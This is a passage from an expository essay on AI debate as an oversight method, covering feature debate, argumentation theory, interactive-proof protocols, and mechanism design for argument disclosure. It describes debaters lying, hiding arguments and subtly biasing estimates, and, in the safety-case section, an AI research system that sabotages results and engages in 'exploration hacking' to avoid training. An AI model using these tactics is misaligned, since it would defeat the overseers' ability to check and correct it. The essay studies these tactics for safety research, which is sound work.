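Both difficulties come partly from limiting the debaters to single facts. Kovařík and Carey consider this the most important thing to change, and suggest letting debaters make high-level claims that commit them to something. In their example, the judge may look at only one pixel of a picture. One debater says that a brown patch in the middle is a dog's ear, and the other says that it is a white cat's collar. They continue until one contradicts an earlier statement or makes a claim about a particular pixel, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues had built a website where people could play a similar game, and reported from informal games that lying was extremely difficult once the debaters knew how to play.

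High-level claims would also solve the exclusive-or problem. The honest debater could state all three bits at once, the opponent would have to name one that was wrong, and the judge would check that bit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, with this kind of challenge, the judge needs to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of n for any question on n bits that debate can settle efficiently.

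Kovařík and Carey say that reasoning about debates with such claims requires effect rules like those in Prakken's review, and a model of how commitments, arguments and answers bear on each other. They suggest using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables whose links show which ones depend directly on which, but add that such networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use. Their most promising improvement therefore requires an account of how claims bear on one another, which is the subject of the literature they had set aside.

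### The advantage of speaking last

The judge's belief can also swing back and forth. Take the exclusive-or of three bits again, all of them 1, but suppose the prior gives each bit only a 1% chance of being 1. The judge expects every bit that has not yet appeared to be 0, and so keeps being surprised:

| Bits revealed | Judge's belief that the answer is 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One | 98% |
| Two | 1% |
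| Three | 100% |

If each debater has only one turn, whoever speaks second controls the result. A second speaker who wants a high belief can always get it to 98%, by revealing a bit if the first speaker has not done so and changing the subject otherwise, while one who wants a low belief can keep it at 3% or less. Every answer between 3% and 98% is therefore optimal, but the true answer, 100%, is not.

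Kovařík and Carey prove that when both debaters give optimal answers, the second speaker gains exactly the distance between those answers. They derive a practical test from this result. If swapping the speaking order changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

The image experiment fits this rule. With four pixels and a liar who did not have to commit to a lie in advance, the honest debater won 51.0% of debates when it went first and 68.4% when it went second. When the liar did have to commit, the honest debater won 83.8% and 86.7%. The order mattered less in the more accurate version of the debate.

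A debate can pass the test and still fail. In the version of the exclusive-or where all combinations are equally likely, the judge's estimate stays at ½ whoever goes last, so swapping the speakers changes nothing even though the outcome is wrong by ½.

### When evidence adds up

Debate does better when each fact is a separate piece of evidence. Kovařík and Carey assume that, once the true answer is fixed, learning one feature tells the judge nothing about the others. They think this is often a reasonable approximation, for example when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Bayes' rule then becomes very simple, because each fact multiplies the odds by a fixed amount whatever else the judge has heard. (Kovařík and Carey use the logarithm of the odds, so that the evidence adds up instead.)

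Suppose a debate is about how likely a used car is to have a hidden fault, and the odds start at 1 to 1. Three facts suggest a fault and multiply the odds by 8, 4 and 2. Two facts suggest that the car is sound and divide the odds by 4 and 2. Together, the facts give odds of 64 to 8, or a probability of 89%. Each debater uses its strongest facts first and changes the subject when it has none left.

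| Turns for each debater | Odds of a fault | Judge's final belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 4 | 67% |
| 2 | 32 to 8 | 80% |
| 3 | 64 to 8 | 89% |

The order of speaking no longer matters, there is only one optimal answer, and it gets closer to the truth with each round. The judge can also sometimes stop early. If a debater's latest fact changed the odds by a factor of 2, two more turns can change them by at most a factor of 4, which may be too little to affect the result.

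Short debates can still go wrong here, because they favour a side with a few strong facts over a side with many weak ones. If one side has a single fact worth a factor of 8 and the other has a hundred facts worth a factor of 1.1 each, the weak facts together are worth a factor of nearly 14,000. But in three turns their side can present only three of them, worth a factor of 1.33 together, so it loses. The error depends on how much evidence each side has left when time runs out, and the omissions cancel if both sides have the same amount left.

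Kovařík and Carey also prove that, for questions on which some features matter much less than others, the judge can get close to the truth long before hearing everything relevant. Each argument reveals one more binary digit of a feature, so the judge learns its value roughly at first and then more precisely. If each feature in the list can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much the answer can vary between worlds and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. When L is 1, the error is at most 1/8 after nine rounds and 1/32 after 25.

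### Withdrawing a conclusion and taking back a move

These results show what one can learn by including the world in the model, but they do not show that Kovařík and Carey were right about argumentation frameworks. Of their two objections, the one about retraction is weaker.

To "retract" can mean to withdraw a conclusion because new information counts against it, or to take back a move, as Paul does when he gives up his claim that the car is safe. Non-monotonic reasoning involves withdrawing conclusions, and Modgil contrasts it with classical logic, in which new information can add conclusions but never remove them. In Dung's theory, nobody takes anything back. After someone mentions the expedited service, the passport argument stays in the graph and only its status changes.

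Dialogue systems, the part of the field that Kovařík and Carey liked, let speakers take back moves, but this does not require non-monotonic reasoning. Prakken notes that most of the philosophers' dialogue systems use a monotonic logic, usually ordinary propositional logic. Mackenzie's 1979 system is one of these, and it lets speakers retract statements.

Kovařík and Carey's judge also withdraws conclusions. In the example with the unlikely bits, the judge is almost sure that the answer is 0, then that it is 1, then that it is 0 again, although neither debater has retracted anything. Any judge who follows Bayes' rule may change their mind like this, because a fact that makes a conclusion likely can make it unlikely when combined with another fact. The judge in the holiday example changes their mind in the same way, from Bali to Alaska and back.

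The two approaches do differ in what they require and what they produce. A Bayesian judge needs a probability for every possible world and ends up with a degree of belief, while an argumentation framework sorts arguments into accepted and not accepted without using probabilities. Whether debaters should be free to take back moves is a separate choice for the designer, and using a framework does not determine it.

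### Where the attacks come from

The other objection is that the theory takes the structure of arguments as given, which is true of Dung's paper. Someone has to supply the graph, and the theory gives no way to tell whether an arrow belongs in it. Heckett and Conitzer (2025) make the same complaint about argumentation theory in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*.

Argumentation researchers have dealt with part of this problem through structured argumentation, in which the user writes down premises and rules of inference, and the arguments and attacks follow from them. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* is a tutorial on one of the main systems. ASPIC+ has strict rules, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, and defeasible rules, whose premises only create a presumption in its favor. It allows three kinds of attack: on an uncertain premise, on the conclusion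 of a defeasible rule, and on the step from premises to conclusion.

The tutorial illustrates them with a story about a man named John. We believe that John was in Holland Park this morning, and we conclude that he was in London because the park is there. Then Jan tells us that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which attacks our premise. If we add that we saw John in the park ourselves, the premise becomes a conclusion based on our senses, and Jan's testimony attacks that conclusion. Finally, we learn that John is suspected of a robbery in the park and that Jan is his friend. This attacks the step from "Jan says so" to "it is so", because people with a reason to lie are not reliable witnesses, but it doesn't show where John was.

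Assumption-based argumentation is simpler, because all attacks are on assumptions. As *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* explains, the user lists some rules, marks certain statements as assumptions, and names a contrary for each assumption. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the contrary of something the other assumes. The passport dispute could look like this:

- Argument a: go to Bali, because it is warm, *assuming* that the passport arrives in time.
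- Argument b: the passport will not arrive in time, because the ordinary service is slow, *assuming* that there is no faster service.
- Argument c: there is a faster service, because expedited service takes two weeks.

The conclusion of b is the contrary of an assumption of a, and the conclusion of c is the contrary of an assumption of b. A program can work out from this that b attacks a and c attacks b, without the user drawing any arrows. Anyone who doubts an attack can see which conclusion and assumption it is based on.

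*Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), a study of debate between language models, takes a much more favourable view of this tradition than Kovařík and Carey do. It describes the history of formal argumentation, including these structured systems, as critical to its own work. One reason it gives is recent research suggesting that language models' reasoning can be mapped onto such structures. If so, argumentation theory may help describe how a model reaches its answers, though the premises in the model's reasoning could still be false.

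Structured argumentation explains where attacks come from, but it doesn't check whether premises are true. The ASPIC+ tutorial stresses that users can choose their own premises and rules, subject to conditions that keep the conclusions consistent with each other. In the other tutorial's main example, someone tempted by a piece of lasagna hesitates because he probably has no fork and his hands are dirty. He then tells himself that he may have a fork after all, and this is enough to justify eating the lasagna, even though nobody checks whether he has one.

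The same thing can happen with the passport. Suppose the expedited service closed last year and neither debater says so. Argument c is false, but nothing attacks it, so the grounded extension is still {a, c} and Bali wins. If someone adds argument e, "the expedited service has closed", then e attacks c and is itself unattacked. This reinstates b, so the grounded extension becomes {b, e} and Bali loses. The passport would be late in both cases, but the theory gives the right result only if somebody mentions the closure.

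In assumption-based argumentation, the false statement can be even harder to remove, because an argument that rests on no assumptions cannot be attacked. If the user enters "expedited service takes two weeks" as a fact rather than an assumption, nobody can challenge c without rewriting the rules.

The theorem that connects winning a dialogue with justification does not help here, because it does not refer to the facts, and Kovařík and Carey's measure of deviation depends on them. Their second objection therefore points to a real gap in the theory.

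Heckett and Conitzer close the gap in another way, by letting the true state of the world limit what each debater can say. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage rises have more often coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each must supply four historical examples. The politician checks all eight, and an economist who gives a false one loses immediately. Both sides can easily find four true examples, so the examples alone don't show which outcome is more common.

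The politician can still learn which side has more evidence by announcing in advance a rule that has nothing to do with wages, such as being more impressed by countries whose names have seven letters. The side with more examples is more likely to have some that fit. Heckett and Conitzer also consider ranking all possible answers at random and favouring the side that gives the higher-ranked one. If an answer consists of four examples, a side with 32 true examples can form 35,960 answers and a side with 8 can form 70, so the weaker side wins only about once in 515 tries.

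This approach works because the judge can check every example and because the number of true examples is what the politician wants to know. However, Heckett and Conitzer show that deciding whether any rule would always pick the right side is NP-complete, so no one knows an efficient method that works in every case.

A designer could add a similar check to an argumentation framework. Kovařík and Carey's judge can perform one experiment, and the graph of the holiday dispute shows where to use it. Bali wins only because c defeats the passport objection, so the judge should call the passport office and ask about expedited service rather than check that Bali is warm, which would not settle the passport question.

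### What feature debate takes for granted

Feature debate avoids the problem of false premises by assuming that debaters make only truthful claims about features. Kovařík and Carey reason that if a debater lied, the opponent would point it out, and the judge could test the claim and penalise the liar. This is a fair argument when the judge can test any feature, as with pixels. Irving and colleagues had already stated this condition, noting that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

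The judge also has to start with the correct prior. This is easy to specify for three bits, but for a holiday it would mean assigning a probability to every possible combination of weather, passport delays and personal taste. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying judges with biased priors, and warn that the failures they found in rare worlds might then become normal. For example, the judge whose belief swings between 1% and 98% would very rarely see three ones if each really had a 1% chance. If ones are in fact common and the judge wrongly believes they are rare, such swings will happen often.

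Feature debate also looks worse than it needs to because the judge is assumed to treat the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. Suppose there are three smoke alarms and each debater has two turns. The honest debater shows that two alarms work, while the opponent, who claims that one is broken, talks about other things. A judge who considers the opponent's motives will conclude that the third alarm works too, because the opponent would have pointed to it if it were broken. Irving and colleagues rely on this inference in their single-pixel game, where a debater who does not use its pixel to expose an alleged lie has in effect admitted that the statement is true.

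*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) gives an extreme example of what a judge can learn in this way. In the example, no single feature carries information about the correct class. The judge receives one feature each from a helpful debater and a hostile one, and still classifies every case correctly by following a rule that the helpful debater can exploit. The burden of proof, which argumentation theorists have long used, is a cruder version of the same idea and does not require the judge to calculate probabilities.

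Even a debate that meets all of these conditions guarantees only that the final answer is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to believe that poor maintenance caused the damage. The debater can prove that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests poor maintenance. Such a debate has no error by Kovařík and Carey's definition, because the question was not about the cause.

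Once debaters use ordinary language, the assumption of truthful claims becomes the hardest one to defend. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) describes a successor to the image experiment in which two models debate a question about a picture in free text, before a judge that cannot see it. Each debater must defend its assigned answer with premises it says it observed in the image. A debater can therefore make false statements about the picture, whereas the pixels in the 2018 experiment could mislead the judge but not be false. The judge can check these statements only against what the other debater says.

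## The case for treating AI debate as a proof system

In a free-text debate, the judge listens to two debaters who know more than the judge does and may be lying. Complexity theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted adviser tries to convince a weak but trustworthy checker that a statement is true, and theorists work out which statements the checker can safely accept. Since 2018, Irving and his co-authors have based their theory of debate on this work, treating a debate as a proof system with two rival advisers.

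The work belongs to computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute relies on this field because it can help show when an oversight method has a desirable equilibrium, when success is impossible, and how large the errors can be.

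### From one adviser to two

In this theory, a program that runs in polynomial time replaces the human judge. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such a program can answer unaided. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that such a program can check.

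Suppose someone asks whether a hundred wedding guests can sit at ten tables so that no two enemies share a table. Finding a seating plan may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished plan by looking at each table. An untrusted adviser can therefore prove that the answer is yes by producing a plan. But no one knows of an equally short way for the adviser to prove that no plan exists.

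Irving and colleagues compare P to training a system on answers that people supply, and NP to training in which people only score what the system produces. They then add a second adviser, Bob, who looks for flaws in what the first, Alice, proposes. If each adviser takes one turn, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, the judge approves?" Alice chooses x, and Bob tries to find a y that makes the judge reject it. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

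Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns in a debate may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any question in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every question that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is thought to be far larger. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook result already turns every question in PSPACE into a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" choices.

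### A formula played as a debate

A small formula shows how this works. Each letter stands for true or false:

there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z such that **(x or y) and y differs from z**.

Alice claims the formula is true, so she chooses x and z. Bob denies it and chooses y. They choose in the order the variables appear in the formula, and the judge then checks one line of this table.

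| x | y | z | Is "x or y" true? | Does y differ from z? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | Yes | No | Bob |
| true | true | false | Yes | Yes | Alice |
| true | false | true | Yes | Yes | Alice |
| true | false | false | Yes | No | Bob |
| false | true | true | Yes | No | Bob |
| false | true | false | Yes | Yes | Alice |
| false | false | true | No | Yes | Bob |
| false | false | false | No | No | Bob |

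Alice has a winning strategy, which is to make x true and, after Bob chooses y, make z the opposite. The formula is therefore true. But if both players chose at random, Alice would win only three games in eight, so a judge who watched one such game would probably draw the wrong conclusion.

Careless play can also let a false claim win. Suppose Alice has to choose z before Bob chooses y. The table stays the same, but the formula is now false, because Bob can always win by copying z. If he doesn't, Alice may still win.

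### One path and the whole tree

Argument games have the same structure as AI debate. In the grounded game, an argument stands if every attack on it has a reply that stands. In both cases, as in dialogical logic, correctness depends on a winning strategy for the whole tree of possible moves, but the judge sees only one path through it, so a single debate is good evidence only if both players are close to optimal.

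The two approaches use the game tree differently. A program can calculate the grounded extension of a fixed argumentation framework without playing the game. In AI debate, if Bob has a hundred turns with two options each, Alice's strategy has to cover about 10³⁰ lines of play. That is too many to calculate, so strong opponents have to play the game instead.

The games also end differently. A player in an argument game loses when it has no attack left, even if a false premise has gone unchallenged. In a proof system, the judge checks the last statement and can do so against outside facts, for example by calling the passport office.

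Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how a judge can settle a large claim by checking one small one. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. She might say four below 8, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob points to the second half, and Alice has to split it in the same way. They keep splitting whichever part has a false count, narrowing the range to four numbers, then two, then one, until Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks that number and rules against her. The same method needs only forty splits for the primes below a trillion.

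This works only if Bob knows the true counts. For a long enough range, neither he nor an honest Alice could calculate them in a reasonable time. The PSPACE theorem doesn't address this difficulty because it assumes both debaters can compute for as long as they like.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols for debaters with limited time. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The paper models a task as a long series of steps in ordinary language, some of which require human judgement. Its first example is drafting a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and having experts read every draft would be far too expensive.

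The simplest version of their cross-examination protocol has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the whole task and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, together with the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that one step, asking a person if it calls for human judgement. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

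| Party | Work on a task of T steps | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Carries out all T steps | Predicts them from what she learned in training |
| Bob | Repeats the T steps and looks for an error | Predicts them in the same way |
| Judge | Checks one step | Asks for a fixed number, however large T is |

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps does not follow from the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by doing the task himself. If every step is right, Alice passes the check whichever step Bob names. The honest debater therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

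The full definition of cross-examination also lets the judge and the debaters question separate copies of a debater, which cannot coordinate their answers. With a language model, this can be as simple as asking the same model again after removing the earlier messages.

The judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 paper on the judge's time applies the same steps to a circuit of elementary operations, each with two inputs. For a circuit of about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to locate the disputed operation, one for its output and two for its inputs.

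All this shows only that the verdict matches what a person would have concluded by carefully following the whole procedure, not that the procedure is good or that the person's judgements are correct. The 2023 protocol also assumes that both debaters can predict those judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit may overestimate the debaters' ability.

### When human answers vary

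People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also built a version for uncertain judgements. They illustrate it with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice follows a plan that excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw. For one study, she estimates a probability of ¾ that a human rater would see such a flaw. If Bob disputes this estimate, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the proportion who see the flaw is close enough to ¾.

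When the result of a step is random, Alice could cheat by picking an unlikely result every time and calling each one bad luck. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018. In the new protocol, Alice and Bob each contribute to a random number that decides the result, so neither can control it alone.

Small errors can still add up over a long task. The number of human judgements needed therefore depends on a quantity K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to changes in those judgements. If the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. K may be low for a plan that averages many judgements, but as large as the number of steps for a plan that fails if any one judgement is reversed.

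The number of human judgements is "constant" in the sense that it grows with K² but not with the length of the task, and it can still be large. When K is 1, the protocol with its published constants requires about 20 million human judgements on a single disputed step. A tighter analysis might reduce the number, but the theorem alone does not show that such debates are practical. The guarantee is also weaker than before. A correct claim wins at least 60% of the time and an incorrect one at most 40%, so one has to repeat the debate and take the majority result.

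The judge has to tolerate small errors in the probabilities, and a debater can exploit this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* proves that Alice can bias her estimates slightly in one direction and still win almost as often, while the record reveals more and more about something outside the question. A partial remedy is to let Bob complain about a persistent drift over many steps as well as about a single bad estimate, but this gives the judge more to check.

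### What training has to supply

These theorems show that an honest strategy exists and wins, but not that an AI system trained on the game's rewards will learn it.

Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle on optimal play. In one failure they describe, both debaters learn to be honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. They add that even if training comes close to optimal play, the hope that nearly optimal debaters make only innocent mistakes is "far from a solid argument".

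Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else one would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their imagined system does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. It works in an isolated data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time, sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

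1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The theorems about debate bear mainly on the second claim. The first needs evidence that training has converged, such as shrinking gains from more training. But training can also level off because a debater avoids certain strategies, such as a good counterargument it is hiding from people, so training never rewards them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and do not yet know how to rule it out. They suggest, among other ideas, freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent against it. If the frozen debater's rewards do not fall much, it was probably not holding back.

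For the second claim, they compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that expands every argument and counterargument and asks simulated human judges about every path. Running M would take far too much computation, and debate is meant to reach the same answers by following one path. In a forum comment, Irving divides the safety of such a scheme into two questions: whether every slightly altered version of the full computation is safe, and whether training for debate produces one of those versions.

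Nobody has proved that M gives true answers. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out during training, but a bias that most judges share would affect M itself, so even a faster method that always gave M's answers would reproduce it. Their argument also requires a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and answers that do not change when the probabilities change slightly. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind.

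*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the same programme, presents the approach as a middle way. Proving that a model always obeys its specification seems too hard, so the programme aims for a guarantee about the equilibrium, together with evidence that training has reached it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that AI researchers have tended to write safety cases for alignment to justify systems that already exist, whereas engineers in industries where accidents can kill use them throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which covers the system from training through use. Still, the sketch concentrates on one hazard, a dishonest research system, and most of the evidence it needs does not exist yet.

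### Questions that do not break into parts

In a proof system, every dispute must end in something the judge can check, and some knowledge may not allow this. An AI that has seen thousands of research projects might recognize that a new one will fail without being able to say why. Buhl and colleagues think this problem may be especially likely in AI research, where people often rely on a sense of which ideas are promising. Justifying such a hunch step by step might take an enormous tree of arguments, if it is possible at all. The 2023 protocol has the same limit, since it covers only work that a person could have checked by reading the full record.

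Breaking a question into parts can also make a false claim look sound. Suppose Alice argues that a drug is safe, but uses "safe" to mean "not fatal" in one part of the argument and "free of side effects" in another. A judge who sees only one part will not notice the change. Cross-examination can catch this, because Bob can ask separate copies of Alice what the word means. The newer protocol in Buhl and colleagues' sketch does not include cross-examination.

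In reply, Irving and colleagues point out that a judge can check one inference without understanding the whole subject. In their example, the debaters dispute a proof in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. They agree on three statements and disagree only about whether a fourth follows from them. A judge who has never studied the field may be able to see that it does. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and want experiments on whether people can make such judgments reliably.

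They also suggest a way to handle conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence. One debater summarises the evidence, and the other challenges whichever part of the summary seems wrong. They are not sure this works in general, but it works well when the pieces can simply be added together, as in the used-car example.

If a question is still out of reach, a debater could win by showing that the debate cannot settle it. Suppose the question is who would win a long board game, and the debate allows only a hundred moves. Alice can claim that this is too few, but she then has to prove it by avoiding defeat for a hundred moves while Bob tries to win sooner.

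This last reply makes debate safer but less useful, because the person still has no answer. It also works only if a debater can show that a question is too hard. That is possible in a board game with a move limit, but a debater with an accurate hunch it can't explain may also be unable to prove that the hunch can't be explained. The judge may then reward an opponent who has a neat but false argument, in which case training will teach both systems to prefer the neat argument. The objection therefore limits the kinds of question the theorems can help with.

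### What changes with a single adviser

For purely mathematical questions, the second debater is unnecessary. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted adviser can convince a polynomial-time checker of any truth in PSPACE, if the checker can ask random questions over many rounds. His method turns the question into algebra, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and tests it with other numbers, such as 17. Human judgement cannot be tested this way, because no one can say how a person would judge a contract in which a clause has the value 17 instead of being present or absent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that theorems of this kind fail when a computation consults a black box such as human judgement, a problem that making two advisers compete avoids.

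Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that competition between debaters requires two systems of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. The objection about ability has less force against cross-examination, where an honest debater can beat a much stronger liar as long as it can carry out the task itself. The objection about truthfulness still applies in full, because the judge accepts a lie if one debater tells it and the other keeps quiet.

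Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single adviser. No single-adviser method can work for every computation that consults human judgement, because the answer may depend on every judgement being right, and the checker would then have to repeat them all. They avoid this problem by considering tasks whose answer stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. A dishonest adviser then has to falsify many judgements to change the answer, so checking a random sample is likely to expose the lie. They argue that tasks involving human judgement ought to have this property anyway, since people make mistakes, and that asking several people and taking the majority view can often create it.

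*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions one language model and may make mistakes while checking its answers. In one example, a conference organiser is checking a schedule for conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. A rival debater could point to the broken requirement, and the organiser would need to check only that one. Without a rival, the organiser would have to check 95 of the 100 at random to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the schedule breaks ten requirements, 29 random checks are enough.

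But extra checks also raise the chance of rejecting a true claim. Suppose the organiser makes a mistake on one check in a hundred and rejects the schedule as soon as a check seems to fail. Over 29 checks, the organiser will reject about a quarter of the schedules that have no conflicts. Zhang and colleagues prove general limits on both kinds of error and work out how many checks keep both acceptably low, though sometimes no number does. Their limit on accepting false claims holds whatever the adviser says, but only if each check has a known chance of catching a false claim. That chance is known when the organiser checks a requirement picked at random from a list, but not when the organiser asks a question such as "can you explain this part?"

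They also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another on two sets of difficult exam questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. Because no people took part, the simulations do not show how often a human checker would make mistakes.

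## Whether debaters gain by hiding or inventing arguments

The theorems about argument games and dialogue systems assume that speakers put forward every argument they have, but a speaker who wants to win may hold some back or make some up. In *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, Rahwan and Larson (2008) studied when this helps the speaker. They used mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which people who pursue their own interests still produce a good result.

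Auctions are the standard example. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the winner pays their own bid, so people bid less than the item is worth to them. If the winner pays only the second-highest bid, nobody can do better than bidding what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do. Rahwan and Larson treat disputes the same way, with arguments in place of bids.

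### A rule that collects arguments

In their model, each player privately holds some of the arguments in a framework. In a trial, for example, a medical expert may hold arguments about the forensic evidence, while the defendant's friends hold arguments about his character. The players each announce a set of arguments at the same time. A program combines the sets and computes the grounded extension. The players agree about which arguments attack which, but want different arguments in the extension.

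The rule is strategy-proof if every player does best by announcing exactly the arguments it holds, whatever the others announce. This standard is demanding because honesty must be the best strategy even for a player who knows nothing about the others.

Rahwan and Larson (2009), in *Argumentation and Game Theory*, use a general theorem called the revelation principle to justify studying a single round of announcements, even though it looks very unlike a debate. If a long and complicated protocol gives every player a plan that is best whatever the others do, one can build a simpler rule under which the players report their information and an organiser carries out those plans for them. Nobody then gains by misreporting. If no such rule can produce a certain outcome, a longer protocol cannot guarantee it either. The simple rule may be impractical, however, because the organiser has to do all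 the players' calculations.

Whether a player gains by hiding or inventing arguments also depends on what counts as winning. In the 2008 paper, each player wants as many of its own arguments as possible in the extension, like a politician who is embarrassed whenever one of their points fails. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, 2009) studies a more common case, in which each player cares about one focal argument and uses its others only to support it. In AI debate, a debater's focal argument would be the answer it defends.

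### When it pays to stay silent

Their main example is a chain in which α1 attacks α2, α2 attacks α3, and α3 attacks α4. One player holds α1 and α4, and its focal argument is α4. Two other players hold α2 and α3. The holiday dispute has the same structure in the version where the expedited service has closed.

| Argument | In the holiday dispute | If everyone announces everything | If α1 stays hidden |
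|---|---|---|---|
| α1 | The expedited service has closed | In | Not announced |
| α2 | Expedited service takes two weeks | Out | In |
| α3 | The passport will not arrive in time | In | Out |
| α4 | Go to Bali | Out | In |

A player who wants to go to Bali and knows about the closure wins only by not mentioning it. The grounded rule is therefore not strategy-proof, even when players cannot invent arguments.

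An argument indirectly attacks another if an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second, and indirectly defends it if the number is even. Three attacks lead from α1 to α4, so α1 indirectly attacks α4, while α2 indirectly defends it because it is two attacks away.

Rahwan and colleagues prove that, when players can only hide arguments, the grounded rule is strategy-proof if no player holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks its own focal argument. To prove this, they add a player's arguments to its announcement one at a time. A new argument can only remove the focal argument from the extension if a chain of an odd number of attacks leads from it to the focal argument. If the player holds no such argument, no addition can hurt the player, so it gains nothing by hiding arguments.

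The player's position must be consistent, and the other players must not be able to expose a contradiction in it by filling in missing steps. In the chain, α1 and α4 seem unrelated until the other players announce α2 and α3.

A player can have a reason to be honest even when this condition fails. Suppose the player who wants Bali also holds α5, "the traveller's old passport is still valid", which attacks α3, the worry about the new passport. Then α3 is out and Bali is in whether or not the expedited service has closed, so the player gains nothing by hiding the closure. More generally, a player with a strong independent reason for a conclusion loses nothing by admitting that another reason for it is bad.

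### Invented arguments

The 2008 paper rules out invented arguments by assuming an outside verifier who can tell whether a player could really hold an argument, and who excludes anyone caught making one up. Rahwan and Larson compare this to a court that disregards everything said by a witness who commits perjury. They regard hiding arguments as the more insidious problem because it is almost impossible to detect.

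In 2009, Rahwan and colleagues removed the verifier, so that players could invent arguments as well as hide them. Their theorem then needs a further condition, that no argument a player lacks would defend its focal argument, directly or indirectly. With that condition added, the grounded rule is strategy-proof, because a player has no harmful arguments to hide and could not help itself by inventing others.

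The holiday dispute does not meet this condition. "Expedited service takes two weeks" defends Bali, so a player would gain by saying it even without any grounds. In a debate in ordinary language, a debater can nearly always think of a sentence that would help if people believed it. The theorem therefore shows when debaters gain by lying, but it doesn't give a designer a way to stop them.

A player can announce only arguments it holds and still not tell the truth. Pan, Larson and Rahwan note in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* that a player may hold an argument without believing it. A player who repeats a false rumour it has heard is honest in the sense that it announces only what it holds.

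### When several positions are defensible

Pan and her co-authors extended the analysis to preferred extensions in 2010. A framework can have several of these, so the rule has to select one. If two players each hold one argument and the two arguments attack each other, no fixed rule can select between them without favouring a particular player or a particular argument. The obvious remedy is to select an extension at random.

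But choosing a preferred extension at random gives players a new reason to hide arguments. In one example with seven players, the first player holds two arguments, and neither attacks the other, even indirectly. If the player announces both, its focal argument belongs to one of three preferred extensions. If it announces only the focal argument, there are two preferred extensions, and the focal argument belongs to one of them. The player's chance of winning therefore rises from a third to a half.

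Pan and colleagues need a much stronger condition to guarantee honesty under a random choice. No chain of attacks, regardless of their direction, may connect a player's focal argument to the player's other arguments. The other arguments then have no bearing on the one the player cares about, which is rarely true of people who argue for something.

The ideal extension, which is the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension, works better. Each framework has exactly one, so nobody has to choose between extensions, and the conditions for honesty are the same as for the grounded extension. But when two answers are tied, it leaves out both, as the grounded extension does. A designer who breaks such ties with a coin flip has to check again whether debaters gain by hiding arguments.

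### Knowing the opponent

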